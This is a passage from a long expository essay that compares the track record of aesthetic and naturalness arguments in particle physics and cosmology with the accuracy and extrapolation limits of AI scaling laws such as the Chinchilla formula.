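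An even larger exception, the cosmological constant, was known before the LHC started. It describes the energy of empty space and is far smaller than naturalness would lead us to expect, and no particle near 1 TeV could fully explain why. Dijkstra counts it and the Higgs mass as two "dire violations" of naturalness, and concedes that nobody has found a compelling reason why nature should always separate its scales. The expectation that scales would separate was therefore a generalisation from cases in which they do. It was reasonable to test it on the Higgs boson, but not to be nearly certain of the result.

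Naturalness was partly an inference from past cases, so its failure is more relevant to AI forecasts than the failure of a mere taste for beauty would be. Forecasters who extend scaling laws also rely on a pattern they can't fully explain, and they need to show that it has passed more tests, or closer ones, than naturalness had by 2008.

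## The multiverse, and the predictions that beauty got right

A multiverse would let physicists stop looking for a natural explanation of the Higgs mass. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate who helped build the standard model, called this "a very attractive prospect" in *Living in the Multiverse* (2005), because every proposed natural solution had problems. He thought some constants might be like the Earth's distance from the Sun, which no fundamental law determines.

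### How a multiverse could arise

*Collisions with other Universes* (Osborne, Senatore and Smith, 2013) describes how inflation could produce separate universes. Space starts in a "false vacuum", a high-energy state that lasts for a while and makes space expand exponentially. Occasionally a small region drops to a lower energy and becomes a bubble. The bubble grows at the speed of light, but the space around it expands so fast that the bubbles never fill it, and new ones keep forming. Physicists call this eternal inflation. Our universe would be the inside of one bubble.

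String theory gives a reason for the bubbles to differ. It requires extra dimensions of space, too small for us to see. Weinberg explains that these dimensions can have tens or hundreds of holes and loops, and that fields can thread each hole or loop in several ways. With 500 holes and loops and ten options for each, there would be 10^500 combinations, which matches the usual estimate of the number of possible ground states in the theory. Butterfield mentions a later estimate of 10^272,000, and says some physicists suspect that none of these combinations has the positive cosmological constant that astronomers observe.

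We can't see other bubbles, but theories about them can have consequences for ours. According to *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation* (2012), a positive curvature of space above about 0.0001, in cosmologists' usual units, would rule out eternal inflation in our immediate past. So far, measurements have shown only that the curvature is below a few thousandths. Weinberg also discussed "split supersymmetry", a version of supersymmetry that abandons naturalness. It predicted a Higgs boson between 120 and 165 GeV and a long-lived gluino. Experimenters found the Higgs boson at 125 GeV but have not found a gluino.

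### Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant

The best-known test concerns the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. Quantum effects that physicists understand well would make it about 10^56 times larger than observations allow. In 1987 Weinberg asked which values would let anyone exist to measure it.

A positive constant pushes matter apart. Matter thins out as the universe expands, while the energy of empty space does not, so that energy eventually dominates and stops new galaxies from forming. A patch of the early universe can become a galaxy only if it is denser than average by at least the fraction

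δ = (729ρ_V / 500ρ)^(1/3)

where ρ_V is the energy density of empty space and ρ is the average density of matter when the first atoms formed, about a billion times today's. If ρ_V is 2.3 times today's matter density, a patch needs to be 0.15% denser than average. If ρ_V is 550 times today's matter density, it needs to be 0.93% denser. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021) gives 550 as Weinberg's upper limit.

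By the 1990s astronomers knew the true value was far below this limit. In *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg therefore asked what value a typical observer would measure. They multiplied how common each value is in the multiverse by the fraction of matter that would end up in galaxies at that value. They assumed all values are equally common within the range that allows galaxies, because this range is tiny by the standards of particle physics and zero is not a special point in it. They compared this to temperatures in Antarctic ice, where zero degrees Fahrenheit is no more or less likely than nearby temperatures.

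In 1998 astronomers found that distant supernovae were dimmer than expected, which meant the universe's expansion was accelerating. The energy density of empty space is about 2.3 times the density of matter. The earlier calculation implied that 12% of observers would see a value that small. Weinberg raised this to 15.6% in 2005, using better data, and found that the median observer would see a value 13.3 times the density of matter. The result depends on how large a clump of matter must be to keep the heavy elements that planets need. Halving the clump's radius lowers the 15.6% to 7.2%.

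### Did the multiverse pass a test?

Raphael Bousso's *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) counts Weinberg's prediction as confirmed. Bousso points out that even being wrong by a factor of 1,000 would be far better than the factor of 10^123 that physicists otherwise have to explain. The prediction was also risky, because Weinberg and his colleagues had concluded that anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that observers must exist, could not explain a value much smaller than the one astronomers found. But it wasn't blind, as Martel and colleagues wrote that there were already "persistent hints" of a positive value up to three times the density of matter, though early supernova results conflicted with this.

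In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Lee Smolin, a physicist who opposes anthropic arguments, objects to counting the upper limit as a success for the multiverse. We know that galaxies exist, so the constant can't be large enough to prevent them, however many universes there are. The calculation about typical observers needs a range of possible universes, but they don't have to be real.

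Another objection is that other constants may vary too. If the early universe had been lumpier, galaxies could have formed despite a larger cosmological constant. The largest constant that allows galaxies grows with the cube of the lumpiness, so lumps ten times stronger would allow a constant 1,000 times larger. Smolin concludes that the lumpiness and the constant are each about a hundred times smaller than their most likely values. *Anthropic Origin of the Neutrino Mass from Cooling Failure* (2015) describes the prediction as confirmed but lists this objection among its shortcomings. Weinberg, crediting Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin, replies that we can still predict the ratio of the constant to the cube of the lumpiness.

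Better models of galaxies have weakened the case further. *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (Barnes, Elahi and colleagues, 2018) simulated universes with cosmological constants up to 300 times ours. Even a tenfold increase made little difference to the number of stars, because star formation in our universe peaked before the expansion began to accelerate.

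Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, calculated how much ordinary matter ever turns into stars under different values of the constant. The share peaks at about 27% for values between a hundredth of ours and ours, and drops below 5% only above 100 times ours, so our universe is among the best at making stars. But if all values are equally common, there are 900 times as many universes with constants between 100 and 1,000 times ours as there are with constants between zero and ours. The median observer would then see a constant 539 times ours, and only 0.5% of observers would see one as small as ours. Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the anthropic approach is wrong or other constants vary as well. Letting other constants vary would save the multiverse idea but make it harder to refute.

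The percentages also depend on how we count observers in an infinite multiverse. Butterfield illustrates this with the share of whole numbers that are odd. If we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half are odd. If we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, two thirds are odd, although both lists eventually include every number. Barnes and colleagues found that whether a multiverse predicts our constant "depends crucially" on the counting rule.

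The cosmological constant may change over time. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports evidence from a survey of millions of galaxies that the energy driving the expansion is weakening. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that another survey's final results don't quite fit the leading theory either. The signal of weakening comes from combining several data sets, and Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) notes that a result from this year has moved part of the evidence back towards a constant. If the energy is fading, physicists will have to redo Weinberg's calculation for a changing quantity.

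Weinberg deserves credit for expecting the cosmological constant to be small and positive when many physicists expected zero. But the simplest version of the multiverse now predicts the constant's size badly, and no one has tested whether other universes exist.

### Searches for colliding bubbles

If another bubble had hit ours, it might have left a faint disc in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Feeney, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *First Observational Tests of Eternal Inflation*, made the first search for such discs, in data from the WMAP satellite. Their program flagged 15 places on the sky, and they discarded four that overlapped a region obscured by the Milky Way. In each of the other 11, the data were at least 40 times more probable without a collision than with one. They concluded that the average number of detectable collisions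 was below 1.6, at 68% confidence. *Forecasting constraints from the cosmic microwave background on eternal inflation* (2015) reports a limit of fewer than four from a later analysis, at 95% confidence.

Osborne and colleagues found no sign of a collision either. They simulated 5,000 skies without collisions, and about 49% of these looked more like a sky with a collision than the real one did. For discs without a sharp edge, more precise temperature maps would hardly help, because the main limit is that we have only one sky.

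These searches rule out some versions of eternal inflation but not the idea itself. Feeney and colleagues point out that no concrete model predicts how many collisions we should see. According to *Optimal analysis of azimuthal features in the CMB* (2013), the expected number is the product of two quantities that are probably exponentially small and one that may be large, so it could easily be almost zero. *Eternal inflation bubble collision signature on CMB remote dipole and quadrupole fields* (Cai, Zhang and Guan, 2025) still calls bubble collisions "observationally unconfirmed" and proposes searching for them using light scattered by distant electrons, which could tighten the limits about tenfold.

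### Predictions that symmetry got right

Symmetry has a much better record in older physics. In 1928 Dirac found an equation for the electron that respected both quantum theory and special relativity. Half of its solutions seemed to describe electrons with negative energy. Dirac first tried to identify them with protons, but protons are far too heavy. In 1931 he proposed a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. In 1932 Carl Anderson, who was not testing Dirac's idea, photographed the track of such a particle, the positron.

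In the early 1960s Murray Gell-Mann arranged the known particles into patterns based on a symmetry. One pattern had ten places but only nine known members. Their masses rose in nearly equal steps, from 1.23 to 1.38 to 1.53 GeV, so the missing particle should weigh about 1.68 GeV. Experimenters at Brookhaven found this particle, the omega-minus, in 1964, at 1.67 GeV.

The charm quark is the closest parallel to supersymmetry. With only three quarks, theory predicted that particles called neutral kaons would turn into their antiparticles much faster than they do. In 1970 Glashow and two colleagues added a fourth quark that cancelled most of the effect. The remainder depended on the new quark's mass, just as the remaining correction to the Higgs mass depends on the masses of the superpartners. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee worked out in 1974 that the charm quark should weigh about 1.5 GeV. That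 November two teams found a particle of 3.1 GeV, which consists of a charm quark and its antiquark.

Dijkstra counts this as a success for naturalness and counts other cases, such as the electron's mass, as successes after the fact. But Gaillard and Lee had a measured number to match, whereas physicists predicting superpartners had to choose how much fine-tuning to accept.

Physicists predicted the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force, from a symmetry that unites this force with electromagnetism. Weinberg published the theory in 1967. It relates the two masses by m_W = m_Z cos θ, where θ is an angle that experimenters measured in the 1970s by studying how neutrinos scatter. With that angle, the theory predicted masses of roughly 80 and 90 GeV, and physicists at CERN found both particles in 1983, at 80 and 91 GeV. The theory also needed a Higgs boson to give the W and Z their mass.

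### Proton decay and other failures

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Glashow tried to repeat this success by uniting the weak, strong and electromagnetic forces in one larger symmetry, called SU(5). Their theory was the simplest of its kind. It puts quarks and leptons (electrons and similar particles) into the same families, so a quark can turn into a lepton and a proton can decay. By the early 1980s theorists expected protons to last about 10^29 to 10^31 years on average.

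Experimenters can test this without waiting that long, because 3,000 tonnes of water contain about 10^33 protons. If protons lasted 10^31 years, about 100 of them would decay each year. In 1983 the IMB experiment, in a salt mine in Ohio, reported no decays of the main predicted kind and put the lifetime above 6.5 × 10^31 years. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since raised the limit to 2.4 × 10^34 years, more than 2,000 times the top of the predicted range. More complicated theories can still fit this limit because the lifetime grows with the fourth power of the mass of the particles that cause the decay, so making those particles ten times heavier makes protons last 10,000 times longer.

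Dirac's taste also misled him. In his 1931 paper on the positron, he argued for magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole, which would explain why electric charge comes in equal units. Nobody has found one, but Dirac didn't predict a mass, so they could be too heavy to make. In 1937 he noticed that two enormous numbers, one describing the weakness of gravity and the other the age of the universe, were about equal. He concluded that gravity weakens as the universe ages. Precise measurements of the distances to the Moon and Mars later ruled this out.

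### Hits and misses

| Prediction | Role of beauty | Date | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly six planets, spaced by regular solids (Kepler) | Geometry | 1596 | Refuted, 1781 |
| The Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (Einstein) | Symmetry, plus a conflict between theories | 1915 | Confirmed, 1919 |
| Positron | Symmetry, plus consistency | 1931 | Confirmed, 1932 |
| Magnetic monopoles | Elegance | 1931 | Untested at high masses |
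| Gravity weakens with time | Numerical coincidence | 1937 | Refuted by the 1980s |
| Omega-minus | Symmetry found in data | 1962 | Confirmed, 1964 |
| Higgs boson | Symmetry | 1964 | Confirmed, 2012 |
| W and Z bosons | Symmetry and unification | 1967 | Confirmed, 1983 |
| Charm quark of about 1.5 GeV | Naturalness, plus a measured number | 1974 | Confirmed, 1974 |
| Protons last at most 10^31 years | Unification | 1974 | Refuted, 1983 |
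| String theory describes all forces | Unification | 1974 | Untested |
| Superpartners exist at some mass | Symmetry | 1977 | Untested at high masses |
| Superpartners keep the Higgs mass natural | Naturalness | 1981 | Refuted for the simplest models |
| Other bubble universes exist | Simplicity of inflation | 1983 | Untested |
| Small positive cosmological constant | Little | 1987 | Confirmed, 1998 |
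| Higgs boson below about 135 GeV in the minimal supersymmetric model | Symmetry | 1991 | Confirmed, 2012 |

Leaving out the cosmological constant, where beauty did little of the work, gives these success rates:

| Predictions made | Confirmed | Refuted | Untested | Success rate, settled cases only | Success rate, untested cases as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1596 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
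| Since 1930 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 67% | 46% |
| Since 1960 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 50% |
| Since 1970 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 29% |
| Since 1975 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% |

So one can get a high success rate by starting in 1960 and ignoring the untested cases, or a low one by starting in 1975 and counting them as failures. The light Higgs boson is also the only confirmed prediction since 1975, so leaving it out would reduce the success rate for that period to zero.

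The list is also not a random sample, because textbooks are more likely to include the positron than the many elegant ideas that failed. The number of failures also depends on how we group them. Branahl names several competing symmetries that might unite the forces, including SU(5) and SO(10). At most one can be the right description, so counting each as a separate prediction would add more failures.

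### Why beauty might sometimes track truth

The philosopher James McAllister has suggested that scientists come to see whatever has worked as beautiful, a process he calls aesthetic induction. Weinberg's account of relativity is an example. Before 1905, physicists tried to use the structure of the electron to explain why they could not detect the Earth's motion through space. Einstein instead assumed a symmetry, and Hendrik Lorentz complained that Einstein had assumed what others were trying to prove. Once relativity succeeded, physicists began to treat symmetry as a good starting point for a theory.

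If McAllister is right, taste should work best on problems like those that shaped it. The table fits this fairly well. The taste for symmetry did well up to the 1970s, then did badly when theorists applied it to energies about a trillion times higher, as in SU(5). But Dirac proposed monopoles and weakening gravity in the same decade as the positron, so a physicist's taste can also fail soon after it succeeds. And if beauty summarises past successes, a physicist who has already taken those successes into account shouldn't count beauty as additional evidence.

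In his 2013 book "String Theory and the Scientific Method", the philosopher Richard Dawid makes the more ambitious argument that theories can gain support without direct tests. One reason is that physicists have searched hard for an alternative and found none. Another is that earlier theories in the same research programme, which had similar support before anyone tested them, turned out to be right. The Higgs boson is his best case, since most physicists believed in it long before its discovery in 2012.

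But someone who applied the argument from past successes in the early 1980s would have had good reason to trust SU(5). It extended the approach that had predicted the omega-minus and the charm quark, and Glashow had worked on both charm and SU(5). Proton-decay experiments refuted it the same year CERN found the W and Z bosons. Past success may justify some confidence in a new theory, but a few successes in one programme can't justify near certainty. String theory is also much further from experiment than the Higgs boson was, so it is unclear whether it is comparable to the earlier successes.

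Branahl is the most sceptical of the three, and complains that physicists keep changing what they mean by beauty. Like Hossenfelder, Branahl sees no good reason to look for a simpler theory when the existing one has no rival. An ugly theory can be very accurate. Stephen Hawking called the standard model "ugly and ad hoc" because it contains 24 numbers that nobody can derive, yet it has passed test after test. Branahl adds that physicists often call a theory elegant only after it has succeeded, which makes elegance look like a better guide than it was.

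However, Branahl draws this conclusion mainly from theories beyond the standard model. This choice favours the sceptic, because successful theories tend to become part of the standard model. If the Large Hadron Collider had found superpartners, physicists would have extended the model to include them. The table's older cases show that symmetry has been a useful guide, as Branahl partly accepts.

Branahl's most useful distinction is between symmetries that physicists discover while making sense of particles and symmetries they impose from the start. The omega-minus came from a pattern in known particles, while SU(5) and supersymmetry began with a new symmetry that no data required. The W and Z bosons are an exception, because nobody had seen the effects that would confirm their symmetry when Weinberg proposed it in 1967. Six years later, experimenters at CERN found neutrinos scattering as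 it predicted, so physicists had evidence for the symmetry a decade before they found the particles. Supersymmetry never had an intermediate success as direct.

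## How accurately scaling laws predict training loss

Scaling laws have made many successful predictions. In several recent tests, a formula fitted to small models predicted the loss of larger ones to within 1%. But researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from formulas that fitted well, and predictions become much less certain for models further from those used in the fit.

### The formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

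L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. L is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

No model can reach zero loss on real text, because nobody can know whether "My favourite colour is" will continue with "blue" or "green". E is the minimum loss set by this unpredictability. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. These two terms together are the reducible loss, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

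The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, they give

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, compared with about 18% at the floor. Doubling the model's size cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 18%. Because the floor is constant, doubling both lowers the total loss only to 1.89.

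### How to spend computing power

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the amount of computation determines the product of N and D. For a given amount, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell as a power law, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that developers should train very large models on a relatively modest amount of data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their figures implied that model size should grow with the 0.73 power of compute, and data with the 0.27 power. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer would make the model 155 times as large but use only 6.5 times as much data. This advice led to large models such as GPT-3.

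Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by a factor of about 32 each in this example. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Their formula gives a loss of 1.98 for Gopher's split between size and data and 1.94 for Chinchilla's. A developer who kept Gopher's split would need about three times the computing power to close this small gap.

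Kaplan and colleagues were right that loss falls smoothly, but they misjudged how to use the trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to several choices of method, including which parameters to count and how carefully to tune small models. Kaplan and colleagues' count left out the table that every language model uses to turn tokens into numbers. Suppose a small model has 10 million parameters, half of them in the table, and a large one has 1 billion, with 50 million in the table. The large model is 100 times bigger, but without the tables it looks 190 times bigger. Choices like this hardly affect the large models, but they change the slope of a trend line that starts from the small ones.

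### The 2024 replication

The 2022 correction also contained an error. To check the formula without the original data, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a published chart. They read each model's size and computing power from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour, then refitted the formula using 240 models.

| | Published fit (before rounding) | 2024 fit |
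|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's size and data | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The published fit had looked odd in two ways. It implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods pointed to about 20, the ratio they trained it with. They also reported that one quantity lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would require about 600,000 training runs.

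This happened because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that their fitting program stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published paper made the fit even worse.

The 2024 constants supported the original advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice robust. But the choice of constants matters for long-range forecasts. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and 100 times its data, the original constants predict a loss of 1.75. Under the 2024 constants, the loss can't fall below 1.82, however much computing power is used.

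### Predictions made before training

The fairest test of a scaling law is to predict a model's loss before anyone trains it. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) did this with models that analyse jets, the narrow sprays of particles from collisions at machines such as the Large Hadron Collider. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 small training runs, then trained five larger models. The largest used 113 times as much computing power as any run in the fit.

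| Parameters | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

These predictions are good, but the small percentage errors make them look better than they are. The measured losses cover such a narrow range that a guess of 0.77 for every model would have been within about 2%. The improvement from the smallest model to the largest is harder to predict. The formula gave 0.0240, which is 13% below the true figure of 0.0276. All five models also trained on the same 3 billion jets, only three times as many as the longest run in the fit, so the test shows little about what happens with far more data.

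The formula is again less reliable for allocating compute. It gave a best model size of 100,000 parameters or fewer for a corpus of a billion jets, which is smaller than any model in the fit and hundreds of times smaller than the rule for language models would give. Uslu and colleagues treat that number as a rough extrapolation. They also could not determine the loss floor, because values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well.

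For language models, the best example is a forecast by Marin, an open AI research project. Marin registered its prediction in advance, so it could not adjust the formula after seeing the result. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the predicted loss for a model with 25 billion parameters was within 0.2% of the actual loss, and that the runs used to make the prediction took 1/300 of the computing power used to train the model.

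This accuracy depended on more than the formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the losses of the seven largest models in Marin's series from those of the 81 smaller ones. The team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while an ordinary Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. Marin's researchers had designed the series so that every model followed one recipe, and they knew how to use the results. A forecaster who only puts published losses into a standard formula shouldn't expect to do as well.

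By 2008, naturalness had one comparable success, the charm quark. Scaling laws have a much better record, but only for predicting loss. Loss can fall smoothly while scores on individual tasks level off or get worse, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

### Rival formulas

The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for size and data, which implies that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much data it gets. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it does. They added one constant, k:

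L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Their fits gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45. They compared the two formulas with a third, called Farseer, on two collections of training runs. For each collection, they measured the average error on models within the range of the fit and on models well beyond it.

| Formula | Constants | Own runs, within range | Own runs, far beyond | Farseer runs, within range | Farseer runs, far beyond |
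|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.81% | 5.17% | 0.77% | 2.46% |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.33% | 0.70% | 0.41% | 2.31% |
| Farseer | 9 | 1.66% | 3.98% | 1.73% | 2.43% |

The Chinchilla and Skaling formulas each accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss within the range of their own runs, but one was seven times as accurate as the other beyond that range.

That doesn't settle which formula is better, because Videau and colleagues invented the one that did better and the 0.70% figure comes from only three models. The formulas did about equally well on the seven most distant Farseer runs, and the extra constant made little difference on the original Chinchilla data.

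The comparison does show that the choice of formula strongly affects the estimates. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, the estimated floor was 1.75 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with Skaling. Neither number measures how unpredictable text really is, because no model in the study came close to its floor. The choice also affects how to divide computing power between model size and training data. At ten times the computing power of the largest Farseer runs, the two formulas' estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of about ten.

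### How errors grow

If a forecaster gets a scaling law's exponent slightly wrong, the error in the predicted reducible loss grows with every order of magnitude of extrapolation. If the exponent is off by 0.01, a prediction four orders of magnitude out is off by a factor of 10^(0.01 × 4), or about 1.10.

| Distance beyond the fit | Exponent off by 0.01 | Exponent off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 5% | 26% |
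| 10,000 times | 10% | 58% |
| 100 million times | 20% | 151% |

At Chinchilla's scale, a 10% error in the reducible loss amounts to about 0.025, or just over 1% of the total loss. But loss falls so slowly that lowering it by this much takes nearly twice the computing power, if model size and data grow in proportion. Lowering the total loss by 5% takes about 28 times the computing power. So a forecast can be close on the loss of a given model and still far off on the computing power needed to reach a given loss.

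In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four collections of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended all these fits to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. The resulting estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection.

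Some of this spread arose because the usual fitting program had not found the best constants. But in an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei made sure that both fits were within 1% of the best possible one, and the fits still disagreed by a factor of 75. Publishing only the best fit therefore hides most of the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from near-optimal fits.

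The estimate of the floor is often the main source of error. Lourie and colleagues estimated scaling laws several times from separate samples, each with 128 runs of models between 4 million and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors and long-range predictions varied widely, because the losses of models that small are too far above the floor to show where it is.

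Assumptions about the loss floor can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where a network rescales its internal signals. When they let each design have its own floor, the formula predicted that the second would eventually overtake the first. When they assumed a common floor, it predicted that the first would stay ahead. They preferred the first design, partly because it did better near the data, where the fits were most reliable.

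### Why straight lines persuade too easily

A power law appears as a straight line if both axes are logarithmic, but many other curves also look nearly straight over a limited range. Suppose the true loss is 1 + 10/x^0.2, where x is the computing power in some unit. As x rises from 1 to 1,000, the loss falls from 11 to 3.5. A straight line through these two points on a log-log plot is only 3% too high in the middle. If each factor of ten takes up 10 centimetres of the vertical axis, the gap is 1.4 millimetres, about the thickness of a marker line.

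A forecaster who extends this line to x = 1,000,000 gets a loss of 1.12, but the true value is 1.63. At x = 1,000,000,000, the line is at 0.36, well below the floor of 1. The early mismatch looked negligible on the plot, but it was the only visible sign of the floor.

Subtracting the floor before plotting solves this problem but creates another. Only the reducible loss follows a straight line, so the analyst has to estimate the floor first, and a convenient estimate can make a curve look straight. The straight line then looks like independent evidence for a power law, even though the analyst's choice partly produced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that slopes can differ between experiments, and treats a scaling law as a local description of the data, not a universal theorem.

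Results can also fall on a straight line when the experiments were poorly chosen. If a researcher always increases model size and data together, they can't tell which of them caused the improvement. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compared a set of runs with this problem to a set that varied size and data more independently. On one body of text, the fitted value of A was about 187,000 with the first set and 119 with the second.

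Finding a scaling law can also depend on how thoroughly researchers search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. They saw a rough one with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. They advise researchers who can't find a scaling law to suspect their settings, model or code.

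This resembles Sutskever's habit of blaming a bug when an experiment contradicts a belief, and it carries the same risk. A researcher who keeps adjusting the settings until the line looks straight will always find a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues guarded against this by checking their laws against models of 268 million parameters, about eight times larger than any in the fit. Better tuning straightened the line and also made the predictions for these larger models more accurate.

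The same safeguard works for comparing rival curves. Researchers should fit every candidate to the same small models, choose the larger test models in advance, and score all the candidates on them. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) did something close to this with 245 runs from the Chinchilla study. It fitted two formulas to the models with up to 4 billion parameters and tested them on the larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for the power law and 0.79% for a formula that allows the logarithms to follow a gentle curve. The less elegant formula was more accurate, though both did well and the test models were not much larger than those used for fitting.

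Scores also need a sensible baseline. An error of 1% is impressive if the losses vary by 50%, but not if they vary by 2%. Reporting the error as a share of the reducible loss, or of the improvement over the largest fitted model, would show which case applies.

### When simplicity earns trust

Nothing so far is a reason to prefer complicated formulas. With enough adjustable constants, a formula can match every quirk of the data, including random noise that won't recur in the next model, which statisticians call overfitting. In an example from *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, as the number of constants rose from two to three to five, the error on the fitted models fell from 4.7% to 2.7% to 2.1%. But the error on three larger models fell at first and then rose sharply.

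The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that this is why simplicity matters in science. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a fitted formula will predict new data:

expected score on new data ≈ score on old data − number of adjustable constants

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the data. For its extra constants to be worth having, a formula with nine constants must score more than 4 points higher than one with five, which means making the old data at least 55 times more probable. Otherwise, the simpler formula should predict better.

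This argument penalizes formulas only for their adjustable constants, regardless of beauty, and a more complicated formula can still be the better choice if its extra constants help enough. Skaling's sixth constant seems to have been worth adding on at least one collection of runs. The Farseer formula's nine constants often made predictions worse, which Videau and colleagues suspect is partly because the formula is hard to fit. The argument would not have helped supersymmetry much either, because that theory has many free parameters.

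Akaike's theorem assumes that new data come from the same source and range as the old. Under that assumption, a simple formula is less likely to mistake noise for a pattern, but the theorem does not guarantee that the pattern continues at 1,000 times the computing power. The straight line in the example above failed even though it had only two constants and no noise.

### Theories of why scaling laws hold

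A good theory could justify extrapolating further by explaining what produces the power law and when it should stop holding. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes two leading explanations.

In the first, a model divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and learns a simple approximation within each. A larger model can use more, smaller cells. If the data vary in d independent ways, halving the width of the cells requires 2^d times as many cells, so the error falls slowly with model size when d is large. For the kind of loss used to train language models, under suitable assumptions, the error should shrink at least as fast as 1/N^(2s/d), where s measures how smoothly the correct answer changes from one input to the next.

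The second explanation is that with more data, a model learns rarer patterns, each of which lowers the loss by less than the one before. Text contains many facts and patterns, a few common and most rare. Suppose the frequency of the r-th most common pattern is proportional to 1/r^z, and not knowing it adds an amount proportional to 1/r^w to the loss. If a model learns each pattern the first time it appears, the loss from patterns it hasn't met falls as 1/D^((w − 1)/z).

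Both explanations give a reason to expect a power law, which curve fitting alone does not. But they depend on quantities that are hard to measure for real text. An exponent of 0.34 for size would fit the first theory if d were about 6 and s were 1, or if d were about 12 and s were 2. Unless someone measures d and s separately, a theorist can choose values to match almost any exponent. The same is true of w and z in the second theory, which also clearly simplifies by assuming that a single example is enough to learn a pattern.

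According to a related theory, described by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and fundamental physics, if the variation in the data follows a power law, the loss can follow one as a result. The question then becomes why the data follow a power law. The theory also implies that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised for language models. The jet models don't seem to follow that rule, since the fit by Uslu and colleagues implies that model size should grow only as compute raised to the power 0.21.

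Besiroglu and colleagues note that some theoretical explanations of scaling laws drew on the constants published in 2022. Two years later, the estimate of β rose from 0.28 to 0.37 because the original fitting program had stopped too soon. A theory that explained the first figure exactly would therefore have explained a fitting error.

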